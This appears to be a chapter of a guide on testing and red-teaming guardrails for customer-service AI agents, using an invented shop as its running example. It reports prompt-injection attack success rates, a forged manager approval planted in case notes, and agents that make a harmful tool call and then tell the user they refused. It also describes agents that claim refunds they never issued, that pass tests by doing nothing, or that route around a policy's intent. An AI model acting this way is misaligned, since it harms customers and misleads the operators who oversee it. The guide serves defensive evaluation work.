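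A team can check what its tests cover by deliberately breaking the guardrail. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) lists fourteen kinds of small fault to plant in a multi-agent system, including a loosened restriction that silently allows a sensitive operation. If the invented shop deletes the 30-day rule from its gate, the day-31 case should fail. If every test still passes, the test set doesn't cover that rule, even if it contains many refund cases.

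### Turning harmless tasks into violations

Writing realistic violations from scratch is slow, so Nakash and colleagues built τ-break, the test set for their CRAFT attacks, by converting existing τ-bench tasks. They used a different method for each setting.

For the airline, they ran an agent with no policy, told to give customers whatever they asked for. They then compared its tool calls with the correct ones:

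ΔA = A_free \ A_gold,

where A_free is the set of calls the policy-free agent made, A_gold is the set of correct calls, and ΔA is whatever appears only in A_free. Some of these extra calls are harmless, so a person inspected each one to decide whether it was a real violation, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. Of the 50 airline tasks, 20 produced a usable case.

For the shop, they instead changed the policy by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, along with a tool for doing so. An ordinary return that was correct under the old policy became a violation if the agent skipped authentication. The change produced 30 test cases.

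The airline method finds violations that customers' requests naturally lead to, but only those the agent happens to commit when it runs without the policy. Adding a rule is easier and produces as many cases as there are suitable tasks, but all 30 cases test the same rule. Neither method creates boundary cases. The invented shop could still use the airline method on its own policy by running its agent without the 30-day limit in a test copy of the shop and having an employee review every extra refund.

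### Violations that use only permitted tools

A guard could pass a weak test by recognising the names of forbidden tools. That achieves little in customer service, because the refund tool is the same whether or not the refund is due. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, AWS, October 2026) therefore presents a test set in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so the guard has to check the amount, whose record it is, or the state of the account.

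The method starts from rule templates in ten families, including amount limits, time windows, access to the customer's own records, and required approval above a certain sum. Software fills in a template for a particular simulated system, so that "each operation must not exceed a limit" becomes "each transfer must not exceed $500", and produces code that checks the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a request meant to break or obey the rule. Claude Sonnet 5, which sees the request but not the policy, then proposes tool calls. The software runs each call on a fresh copy of the system and records the result. The label depends on what the agent proposed, regardless of what the request was meant to cause.

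Shang and colleagues kept 1,374 of 2,160 candidate conversations, half with a violation and half without. They kept a conversation only if the code check gave a definite result and a human reviewer approved the label a model had proposed. In a later blind review of 100 conversations, a reviewer agreed with 98 of the labels and found no violation in the other two, which had been labeled as violations. The labels therefore look reliable, though one reviewer's agreement on a sample can't establish that. Dropping cases the code couldn't decide also leaves out the disputed requests that cause a real shop the most trouble.

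The main test has 1,070 of the conversations, from systems whose names resemble those used in training. In the last three rows of the table, the agent proposes calls without seeing the policy, and a separate guard judges them.

| Set-up | Violation went through | Legitimate request refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
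| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after ten rounds of training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The first row checks the test itself. An agent that doesn't know the rules breaks them almost every time, so if no violation occurs with a guard in place, the guard very likely prevented it. Results were similar on the other 304 conversations, which came from systems with unfamiliar names, but these used the same rule templates, so they don't show that the guard would handle new kinds of rule.

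Training more than halved the violations and doubled the false refusals. The guard can flag a call for verification without blocking it, and the table counts only blocks. The untrained guard already flagged or blocked most violations, so much of the change came from blocking calls it had previously only flagged. When Shang and colleagues counted every flag as a block, violations fell to 3.2% for the untrained guard and 3.0% for the trained one, with false refusals at 14.6% and 12.5%.

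Shang and colleagues didn't compare their guard with complete code checks, which they say a company can use directly when it has them. The invented shop can code most of its refund rules, so the method of building tests is more useful to it than the results for the guard. But each violation has to be visible in a single call, so the test set wouldn't reveal a guard that allows too many small refunds. The approval rule also checks only that an approval field is filled in, not that anyone approved.

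### Scoring by what changed

The most reliable evidence of what an agent did in a test conversation is the difference between the records before and after. An agent can write that a refund is on its way without having issued it, and a judge reading only the chat might pass the agent. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes scoring programs for agent tests, has an explicit rule that the conversation can't override the records where the records can settle a question. τ³-Bench, the 2026 version of Sierra's test, also scores its banking tasks by the database updates rather than by "how polished or convincing the conversation sounds" (Barres and colleagues).

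"Records" has to include everything that leaves the system, because a reset link sent to a stranger, as on Instagram, may not change any field on the victim's account. A test of the invented shop should therefore capture outgoing e-mails and payments as well as the customer database. It should also confirm that nothing else changed, since an agent may issue the right refund but also cancel the wrong order.

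Wrong writes are decisive when tests are scored by the database's final state. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each extra or missing write call in τ-bench's airline setting cut a model's odds of success by 87% to 96%, compared with 4% to 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a needless lookup doesn't change the database. The final state also doesn't show whether the agent looked up data it shouldn't have or made a change without confirmation, so the shop also has to check the log of tool calls and approvals.

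### What an agent scores by doing nothing

As the NOMOS results showed, an agent can pass many airline tasks without changing any records, because the right outcome in those tasks is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) measured this on τ-bench with an agent that ends every conversation immediately. That agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. When τ-bench came out, GPT-4o solved about 35% of the airline tasks in single attempts, slightly less than this agent did. Because the agent always behaves the same way, it also passes the same tasks every time they are repeated.

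An agent that prints all the data it can find scored slightly higher still, at 40% and 9.6%. τ-bench only searches the messages for the required text, so if that text is just "4", a long enough message will probably contain it.

It is reasonable to score an agent that does nothing as safe on these tasks if the only question is whether a forbidden change went through. But these tasks shouldn't be combined with the ones that require a change into a single success rate, because then a guardrail that blocks everything can look like an improvement. The invented shop should report allowed and forbidden cases separately. It can also run two dummy agents, one that does nothing and one that grants every request. With two allowed and two forbidden cases per rule, each dummy should score 100% on one group and zero on the other. Any other result points to a fault in the tests.

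Zhang and colleagues used a more thorough version of this check in November 2026. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, they altered the correct sequence of calls. The scorer should reject the altered sequence if they dropped a step or slightly changed one value, but accept it if they only added a harmless lookup.

| Result of the check | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scorer gave the right verdict on every version | 89 |
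| Scorer rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss | 33 |
| Doing nothing passed the database comparison | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the scorer caught only 53% of near misses on average. All 24 tasks in the last row came from the airline, and an agent that did nothing would get full marks on 23 of them. The scorer never rejected an equivalent, so in this audit all its errors favoured the agent.

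### A permitted route that nobody foresaw

Scoring can also fail an agent for following the policy. τ²-bench's airline doesn't let passengers change a basic economy flight, so refusing is the correct response in the answer key. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 instead offered to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight, because the policy lets basic economy passengers move to a higher cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights. Each step was allowed, but the final records didn't match the key, so the scorer counted a failure. In other conversations, the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification.

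Whether the model was wrong depends on what the airline meant. If the rule exists to make people pay for flexibility, the model served the passenger well, because she paid for an upgrade. If the airline wants no changes to these tickets by any route, the model obeyed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. Anthropic acknowledges this gap. When its researchers rewrote the policy to rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using these routes.

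A company that finds such a route in its own tests should first decide whether to allow it, then correct either the policy or the expected result. The invented shop's agent isn't allowed to change the address on an order after it ships, but before then it could cancel the order and place it again at a higher price. Someone at the shop has to decide whether that counts as help. Only marking the case as failed would leave that undecided, and the next customer might get the opposite answer.

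### Errors in τ-bench and its corrected versions

Some of τ-bench's answer keys break the policy they are supposed to test. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found a retail task whose key has the agent exchange an item for an identical one, which the shop forbids. In an airline task, the key has the agent send a $150 certificate to a delayed passenger, although the policy requires her to have changed or cancelled her booking first and she had done neither. Other tasks are vague. In one, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when she has two on file, and the key accepts only one. By the researchers' count, 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 retail scripts lacked necessary detail.

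They published a repaired version, τ-Bench Verified, in December 2025. It accepts any outcome that complies with the policy, such as a booking with either no bags or three free ones. Anthropic had made its own corrected airline set for τ²-bench a month earlier. The table compares airline scores before and after each repair.

| Model | Tested by | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
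| GPT-5 | Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cuadron and colleagues | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Cuadron and colleagues | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63.0% | 77.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last to first among the three models Cuadron and colleagues tested, so the errors had distorted the ranking as well as lowered the scores. Anthropic had an interest in correcting errors that lowered its new model's score, but it submitted its fixes publicly, and the scores of all three of its models rose. Anthropic also advises against using the airline section to compare models or measure how reliably they follow policy.

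Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading logs. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that better models failed more often, and checked these by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Removing those 25 raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some increase was bound to happen, since the search began with tasks that agents failed, but the manual check makes it unlikely that these tasks were merely hard. Princeton's clean version of the airline test excludes nearly as many tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page.

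Sierra included many of these repairs in τ³-Bench, its March 2026 release, which fixed airline, retail and telecom tasks. Zhang and colleagues audited banking tasks from the same release, so their airline tasks were probably the corrected versions. If so, the repairs corrected wrong answers but left the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, and scores on the original airline tasks measure an agent less precisely than their decimal places suggest.

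A company's own tests will contain similar mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) has 580 tasks with emotional customers. Its developers replayed the correct calls for each task to confirm they worked, but a manual review still found 101 tasks (17%) that needed correcting. They also had a person act as the agent on selected tasks that every model had failed on every attempt, and the person completed them. The invented shop can do the same with any allowed case that its agent never passes. If an employee with the same tools and policy can't complete it either, the test is probably at fault.

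## Running red-team tests and reading the numbers

A test set covers the requests that somebody thought to write down. In red-teaming, testers try to make the agent break its rules, and they often find requests that nobody had thought of. The result is usually an attack success rate, which is easy to misread because it depends on what the testers knew, how many times they could try and what counted as a success.

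### Planning and running the test

The company first describes the forbidden result in terms of its records. At the invented shop, one forbidden result is that an account's e-mail address changes during a chat with somebody who has not logged in to that account. Two people reading the same records would agree on whether that had happened, but "the agent mishandles an e-mail change" is too vague to score.

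The plan also states what the testers know. An impostor who has found an old parcel label knows a name, an address and an order number, while a former employee may know the whole policy and how the gate works. The shop should test both, because customers learn something about the rules from every refusal, and an agent that depends on keeping its rules secret won't stay safe for long. Finally, the plan limits the number of messages per chat and chats per tester.

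The test runs on a copy of the system with invented customers. The copy has to include the gate, the approval screen and the service that sends login resets, because the flaw at Instagram was in the software behind the assistant. Software restores the copy to the same starting state before each attempt. Otherwise, an address changed in one attack could make the next attack look successful.

Fixed attacks are the cheapest to run. The shop can repeat them on every new version of the agent and compare the results, but developers may have tuned the agent to those texts. In automated tests, a language model plays the attacker and revises its approach after each failure, as CRAFT's simulated customer did within a conversation. Human testers are slower and cost more, but are better at noticing attack routes that no designer had considered.

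An adaptive attack is one revised to get past a particular defence, and a defence that has faced only fixed attacks remains largely untested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which beat most of them over 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

When an attack seems to have worked, someone confirms it in the records. The developers then fix the cause, and the testers rerun everything, including the legitimate requests, in case the fix blocks honest customers. The testers should also withhold some successful attacks from the developers, because a fix that only matches the wording of the reported attacks would pass a rerun of those attacks but fail on the withheld ones.

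### Customer-service attacks in DTap

DTap, the platform Sankar and colleagues used to test LeanGuard against attackers, follows much of this procedure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*) built it by simulating more than 50 services in 14 domains, including banking, travel and customer service, and released it in May with 3,876 red-team tasks and 2,806 legitimate ones. Each red-team task has its own program that checks the resulting state, such as whether an unauthorised payment went through, so no model has to judge the conversation.

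An automated attacker developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's agent software. It took up to ten rounds, using the result of each check to revise the next attempt. Chen and colleagues selected attacks that worked there and replayed them unchanged against other agents, so the attacks were adapted only to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's other models may have done worse partly because they resemble GPT-5.1, and a low attack success rate for another company's model doesn't show how well it would resist attacks developed against that model.

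The customer-service tasks cover six kinds of harm. The table gives the attack success rates for GPT-5.4. In DTap, an attack is direct if the user is the attacker, even if planted text helps, and indirect if the user is honest.

| Risk category | Forbidden result | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | A refund or credit that breaks the company's limits | 95.0% | 17.6% |
| Policy misrepresentation | The agent states a rule that doesn't exist | 100.0% | 57.9% |
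| Cross-customer abuse | The agent acts on another customer's account | 84.2% | 100.0% |
| Disclosure of personal data | The agent reveals another customer's details | 59.1% | 43.2% |
| Abusive communications | The agent sends a customer a threatening e-mail | 28.6% | 53.8% |
| Bulk destructive actions | The agent cancels orders or closes cases on a large scale | 21.1% | 55.6% |

Direct attacks worked best when the request resembled ordinary support work. A refund request can be legitimate, so a fraudulent one is harder to spot than a request to cancel dozens of strangers' orders. Chen and colleagues also gave the agents the malicious goals in plain words, with no attack technique. Only financial fraud succeeded that way, in 25% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 10% for three other agents. A company that tested only plain requests would have found few problems.

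The high rates for cross-customer abuse should worry any company whose tools let the model choose which account to act on. The invented shop's tools take the account from the session identity, so the same attacks would fail there whatever the model did.

Results varied greatly between agents. Each agent in the next table combines a model with a framework, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. All figures are for customer service.

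| Model and framework | Legitimate tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 91.4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 90.9% | 17.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 91.3% | 40.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 89.1% | 61.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 89.7% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 91.3% | 70.2% | 53.9% |
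| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 77.7% | 27.6% | 23.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI Agents SDK | 77.1% | 31.2% | 21.4% |

The first six agents completed about nine in ten legitimate tasks, but their failure rates under direct attack ranged from 1.3% to 70.2%, so how well an agent does its job is a poor guide to its security. The framework matters too. Direct attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. A company has to test the agent it will run, because a published figure for the model alone could be far too low or too high.

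These rates are for agents that could pay refunds and change orders without human approval. Chen and colleagues chose that setting to measure the worst case, and they acknowledge that live systems typically require approval for high-impact actions. Many of the attacks also tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which an outsider couldn't easily do at a shop that writes its own descriptions. Averaged over eight agents, indirect attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time when they used only text planted in records, 33.3% when they used only tool descriptions, and 42.2% when they used both. The 24.1% figure is the most relevant to the invented shop, although each figure comes from a different set of attacks.

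In one indirect attack, an honest customer's case notes contained a forged approval from a manager. She asked for a small credit because her order was late, and the policy capped such credits at $100. Gemini 3 Pro found the forged approval and granted $325, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the cap. A limit in the credit tool's code would have prevented either model from granting more than $100.

### Agents that act first and refuse afterwards

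Some agents in DTap carried out a harmful tool call and then refused the request. In one run, GPT-5.2 wrote prohibited content into a customer's record, then told the user it couldn't help. Chen and colleagues saw this often in agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. They suspect the cause is batching, in which the model requests several tool calls together and has little chance to consider the effect of each. Claude Code and OpenClaw make calls one at a time. The explanation is plausible, but the frameworks differ in other ways, so a proper test would change only the batching.

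A tester who reads only the agent's last message would record such a run as a correct refusal. A filter on the agent's replies would also miss the problem, and it would run only after the change was made. A gate that checks calls before they run can prevent the harm, provided it checks each call in a batch separately.

The refusal may even make the harm last longer. If the invented shop's agent changed a delivery address and then told the customer that it couldn't, she would have no reason to check her order.

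### The Gray Swan competition

A program generated most of DTap's attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest source of evidence on human attackers, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their policies in 44 simulated settings. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its policies repeatedly, and did so for every type of forbidden behaviour.

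Dividing successes by attempts gives the competition an overall success rate of 3.4%. The published rate is 12.7%, which divides by user sessions instead, presumably because one session could contain several attempts. Both rates are correct, but a company that compared its own rate per attempt with the published rate per session would think its agent safer than it was.

Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to account changes, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. But direct attacks succeeded more often against most of DTap's customer-service agents. DTap's direct attackers could also plant text, which may explain part of the difference. A company shouldn't assume that either route is safer.

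After the competition, the researchers replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models. With one attempt per forbidden behaviour, the models broke their policies on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most models approached 100%. Those rates apply to an attacker who already has proven attacks, so they overstate what a beginner could do. But attackers can share what works, and these attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

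The models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The finding that attacks transfer between models is more likely to still hold. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so a company should try the old attacks on a successor model before switching to it.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker needs to succeed only once, while customers need the agent to work every time. τ-bench's pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits customers. The matching measure for attacks is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If c of n recorded runs succeed,

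pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, pass@k becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k becomes p^k.

Even a small success rate per attempt can make a success likely over many attempts. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.02%.

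Real attempts are rarely independent. For example, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 70.0% of single attempts on the airline cases. If attempts were independent, it would succeed in 1 − 0.3^4, or 99%, of the cases within four attempts. Nakash and colleagues measured 85.0%. They also published the rates for two attempts (79.2%) and three (83.8%), and only one pattern of results over the 20 cases fits all four averages.

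| Successful attacks out of four | Cases, from the published rates | Cases expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8 |

The agent resisted every attempt in three cases and failed every time in eleven. The 70% average describes very few of the cases. In the eleven that always failed, an attacker would hardly need a second try, and the developers should look for a rule the agent regularly gets wrong. Four more attempts of the same kind on the three it resisted would probably achieve little. A company with a fixed testing budget therefore usually learns more from testing new cases than from repeating old ones.

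In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% over ten and 63% over a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would give 38% over ten, which is fairly close to the measured result, but 99% over a hundred, which is much too high. The formula for independent attempts is a useful warning that small rates add up, but it can't replace a measurement at the relevant number of attempts.

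The setting also changes how much persistence helps an attacker. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published account of its tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. A support agent with a few narrow tools is probably closer to the restricted environment, but neither test involved customer accounts.

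The invented shop should therefore report its attack success rate for one attempt and for the largest number of attempts its live system allows. If the shop suspends account changes after five blocked requests, five attempts is a sensible maximum to test. If customers can keep opening new chats without limit, the shop needs to test a much longer series of attempts.

### What zero successes can prove

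Suppose 300 independent attempts on the invented shop's agent all fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have occurred yet. To find how high it could plausibly be, a tester looks for the rate at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If none of n attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.02% takes about 15,000. Few companies will run that many conversations for each forbidden result. Where a rule can be written as a comparison in code, testing the code at its boundaries gives much stronger evidence for far less work.

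The arithmetic also works only if the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 attacks run ten times each, and each attack gave the same result every time, the shop would have only 30 independent results and a limit of about 10%.

A few successful attacks also leave a wide range of plausible success rates. Six successes in 300 attempts is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. If three of 300 attempts succeeded against the next version of the agent, the drop could easily be luck.

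Results for small categories are even less certain. DTap reports that 100% of indirect cross-customer attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, but this appears to rest on six cases, since every agent's rate in that category is a multiple of one sixth. If the true success rate were 61%, all six attacks would still succeed in about one test out of 20. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code stopped every direct attack in the same category, apparently 19 of them, but the true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as about 15%.

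Newer models have produced more attack success rates at or near zero, a large improvement over the models of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate over 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

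A confidence limit also covers only the kinds of attack in the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. But the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in one situation, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as text that users paste in themselves. An honest customer may paste in a fraudulent e-mail and ask whether the shop sent it, and a test that used only web-page attacks would not reveal this weakness, even if thousands of those attacks failed.

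AI labs also measure general behaviour that is relevant to account changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. That is a reason to try the model, but a shop can't learn the failure rate of its own refund tool from a comparison with earlier models.

### Attack success beside ordinary service

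An agent can have a low attack success rate because it refuses everything or because it lacks the skill to carry out the attacker's request. Chen and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, which seemed safer than GPT-5.4 in DTap, rarely refused, and many attacks failed because it couldn't complete the steps. Improving only its tool use could make it more dangerous.

A report should therefore give the attack success rate alongside the false refusal rate and the task success rate. Task success can be low even when the guardrails block nothing, because the agent may choose the wrong tool or give up. Running the legitimate requests with and without the guardrails separates these failures from the ones the guardrails cause. Without that comparison, LeanGuard's read-only test on DTap would look like a clear success, even though the gate also stopped most of the legitimate customer-service work.

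Model developers face the same trade-off. In computer security tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models in its comparison but refused malicious requests least often. Reporting only how a model handles malicious requests, or only how it handles legitimate ones, would make a change in strictness look like simply an improvement or a failure.

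The invented shop might report that testers who knew the policy made 300 attempts across 60 cases, and that 3 attempts changed a stranger's e-mail address. It might also report that the agent completed 178 of 200 legitimate requests, and that the guardrails wrongly blocked 9 of the other 22. These counts are useful because readers can calculate the rates and their uncertainty from them, and can see that the guardrails did not cause most of the failed requests.

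Suppose the shop then tries a stricter version, which cuts attack success from 4% to 1% but lowers task success from 90% to 80%. If 10 attackers a day each try once, the change would prevent about two successful attacks a week. The shop also serves 9,990 honest customers a day, and about 7,000 more of them a week would leave without what they came for. If the attacks are $20 refunds, the change would do far more harm than good. If they are account takeovers, the shop could apply the stricter version only to e-mail changes and login resets, where it would affect far fewer people.

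## Combining the layers and watching them in use

No single guardrail stops every wrong account change, so companies combine several. An extra layer helps only if it catches cases the others miss. Otherwise it adds delay and false refusals but little protection.

### What another layer adds

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach the invented shop, and its input filter and model judge each miss 10% of attacks in separate tests. The filter lets 100 attacks through. If the two layers fail independently, the judge misses 10% of those, so 10 attacks (1% of the total) get past both. But attacks that get past the filter may also be more likely to get past the judge. If the judge misses half of those 100, 50 attacks (5% of the total) get past both. The shop can't determine from the separate tests whether the layers fail independently.

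Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that see the same input:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A ρ of zero gives 1% in the shop's example, and a ρ of about 0.44 gives 5%.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured what layers are worth on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that searched the text of each action for forbidden patterns, and the others were model judges.

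| Layers combined | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges that each miss 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules that miss 13.4% and a judge that misses 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Using judges from different companies helped little. Three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 actions. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stopped 13 of those, while adding the rules instead stopped 28. An action sent to a human counts here as not stopped. A DeepSeek judge, tested on part of the same material, also tended to miss the same actions as the other judges.

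The rules did so well partly because their developers had tuned them on some of the same material. On 87 dangerous actions of less familiar kinds, the rules missed 52.9%, so they would have added little even to a fully independent judge. The actions also came from tests of a general security tool, not a support agent, and no attacker adapted to the layers. The results are good evidence that similar judges fail on the same actions, but they don't show how much protection a shop's gate would add.

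Improving one layer may not improve the combination. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A company should therefore choose its next improvement by looking at what gets past all the layers.

### Layers that share a weakness

An input filter and a model judge that read the same chat can both let through the same false claim, such as a customer saying her lamp never arrived. A gate that checks the courier's record fails for different reasons, such as a wrong delivery date.

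Layers made of ordinary code can share weaknesses too. If the login system ties a chat to the wrong account, the account lookup shows the wrong customer's details, the gate's ownership rule passes, and the approval screen goes to the wrong person, because all three depend on the session identity. The warning that the shop sends to the real owner's existing contact details is still useful, because it reaches somebody outside the chat.

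To decide which layer must hold, the shop can assume that the model is fully persuaded and will propose any call the attacker wants.

| Failure | Layers that make it less likely | Layer that must hold if the model is fully persuaded | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts for the wrong person | Instructions, model judge | Login system and tools limited to the session's account, with a fresh login for e-mail changes | A thief controls the customer's unlocked device |
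| The agent breaks the policy for the real customer | Instructions, model judge | Gate that checks dates, amounts and order status in the records | She falsely says that the lamp arrived broken |
| The agent obeys planted text | Lookups without gift notes, input filter, model judge | Approval screen that software builds from the exact call | She approves without reading |
| The agent makes a mistake | Clear instructions, narrow tools, model judge | Gate for rule violations, approval screen for wrong details | The agent wrongly refuses, so there is no call to check |

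None of the layers in the third column relies on a model's judgement. The instructions, filter and judge are still useful because they can catch problems that the records don't show. They can also correct the agent before a customer runs into a blocked call. The shop can't tell from its records whether a claim about a broken lamp is false, so it relies on refund caps and staff review to limit its losses.

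### Experiments that add or remove layers

Millstone and colleagues tested a boundary between agents and company systems. Their results suggest that where a layer acts matters more than the number of layers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, adding the boundary cut failures from 59.5% to 1.0% without data-handling rules in the prompt, and from 61.9% to 0.0% with them. When the researchers replaced the boundary with a model that reviewed the agent's replies, failures stayed at 58.6%, because the review came after the agent had read the data or changed a record. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, and the agent completed 58.7% of tasks, compared with 66.2% with the boundary.

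An extra layer can also make an agent worse. In the airline tests of JevAct, replacing the full-size model judge with a smaller one cut GPT-4.1's success from 72% to 58%, below the 68% it reached with code checks alone. *Think Before You Act* reports these figures from a single run of 50 tasks, so chance may explain part of the drop. In a repeated test, GPT-4.1 again did worse with the smaller judge than with the larger one, but other agents showed no consistent pattern.

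Combined safeguards can refuse more harmless requests than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around older open-weight models and sent them harmful requests. From the separate results, they estimated that the full set would refuse 60% of a collection of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. More attacks also got through than they had estimated. They tested chat models without customer accounts, so the rates don't transfer to a shop, but the gaps between estimates and results are a good reason to test the assembled system.

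No published experiment appears to have tested a login system, approval screen, gate, judge and staff review together on customer accounts against attackers who know the design. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as a key unanswered question whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough.

The invented shop can collect some of this evidence by rerunning its red-team tests with one layer switched off at a time. It also has to run them with pairs of layers switched off. If the gate and the judge both catch the same forbidden refund, switching off only one of them won't change the result, and the shop might wrongly conclude that it needs neither.

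### Official guidance and staged release

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guide recommends overlapping layers of security and gradually increasing what an agent may do. It refers companies to NIST's zero trust architecture, which requires systems to verify all requests, even those from inside the network, and to OWASP's lists of threats. It warns that OWASP's 2025 list may miss some attacks unique to agents.

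The guidance reports no tests of its recommendations. It recommends having redundant agents check each other's outputs, but Yang's results suggest this will achieve less than it seems to if the agents are similar models. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, that would rule out e-mail changes and login resets. A shop could let its agent start such a request and have the login page and gate decide it, but the agencies don't say whether that is enough.

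The invented shop releases its agent in four stages:

1. The agent proposes changes and the gate records its decisions, but nothing runs. Staff handle the requests, then compare their decisions with the gate's.
2. In 1% of chats, the agent can cancel orders and change delivery addresses.
3. The agent can do both in every chat, and can issue refunds under $50 in 1% of chats.
4. E-mail changes and login resets come last, again starting with 1% of chats.

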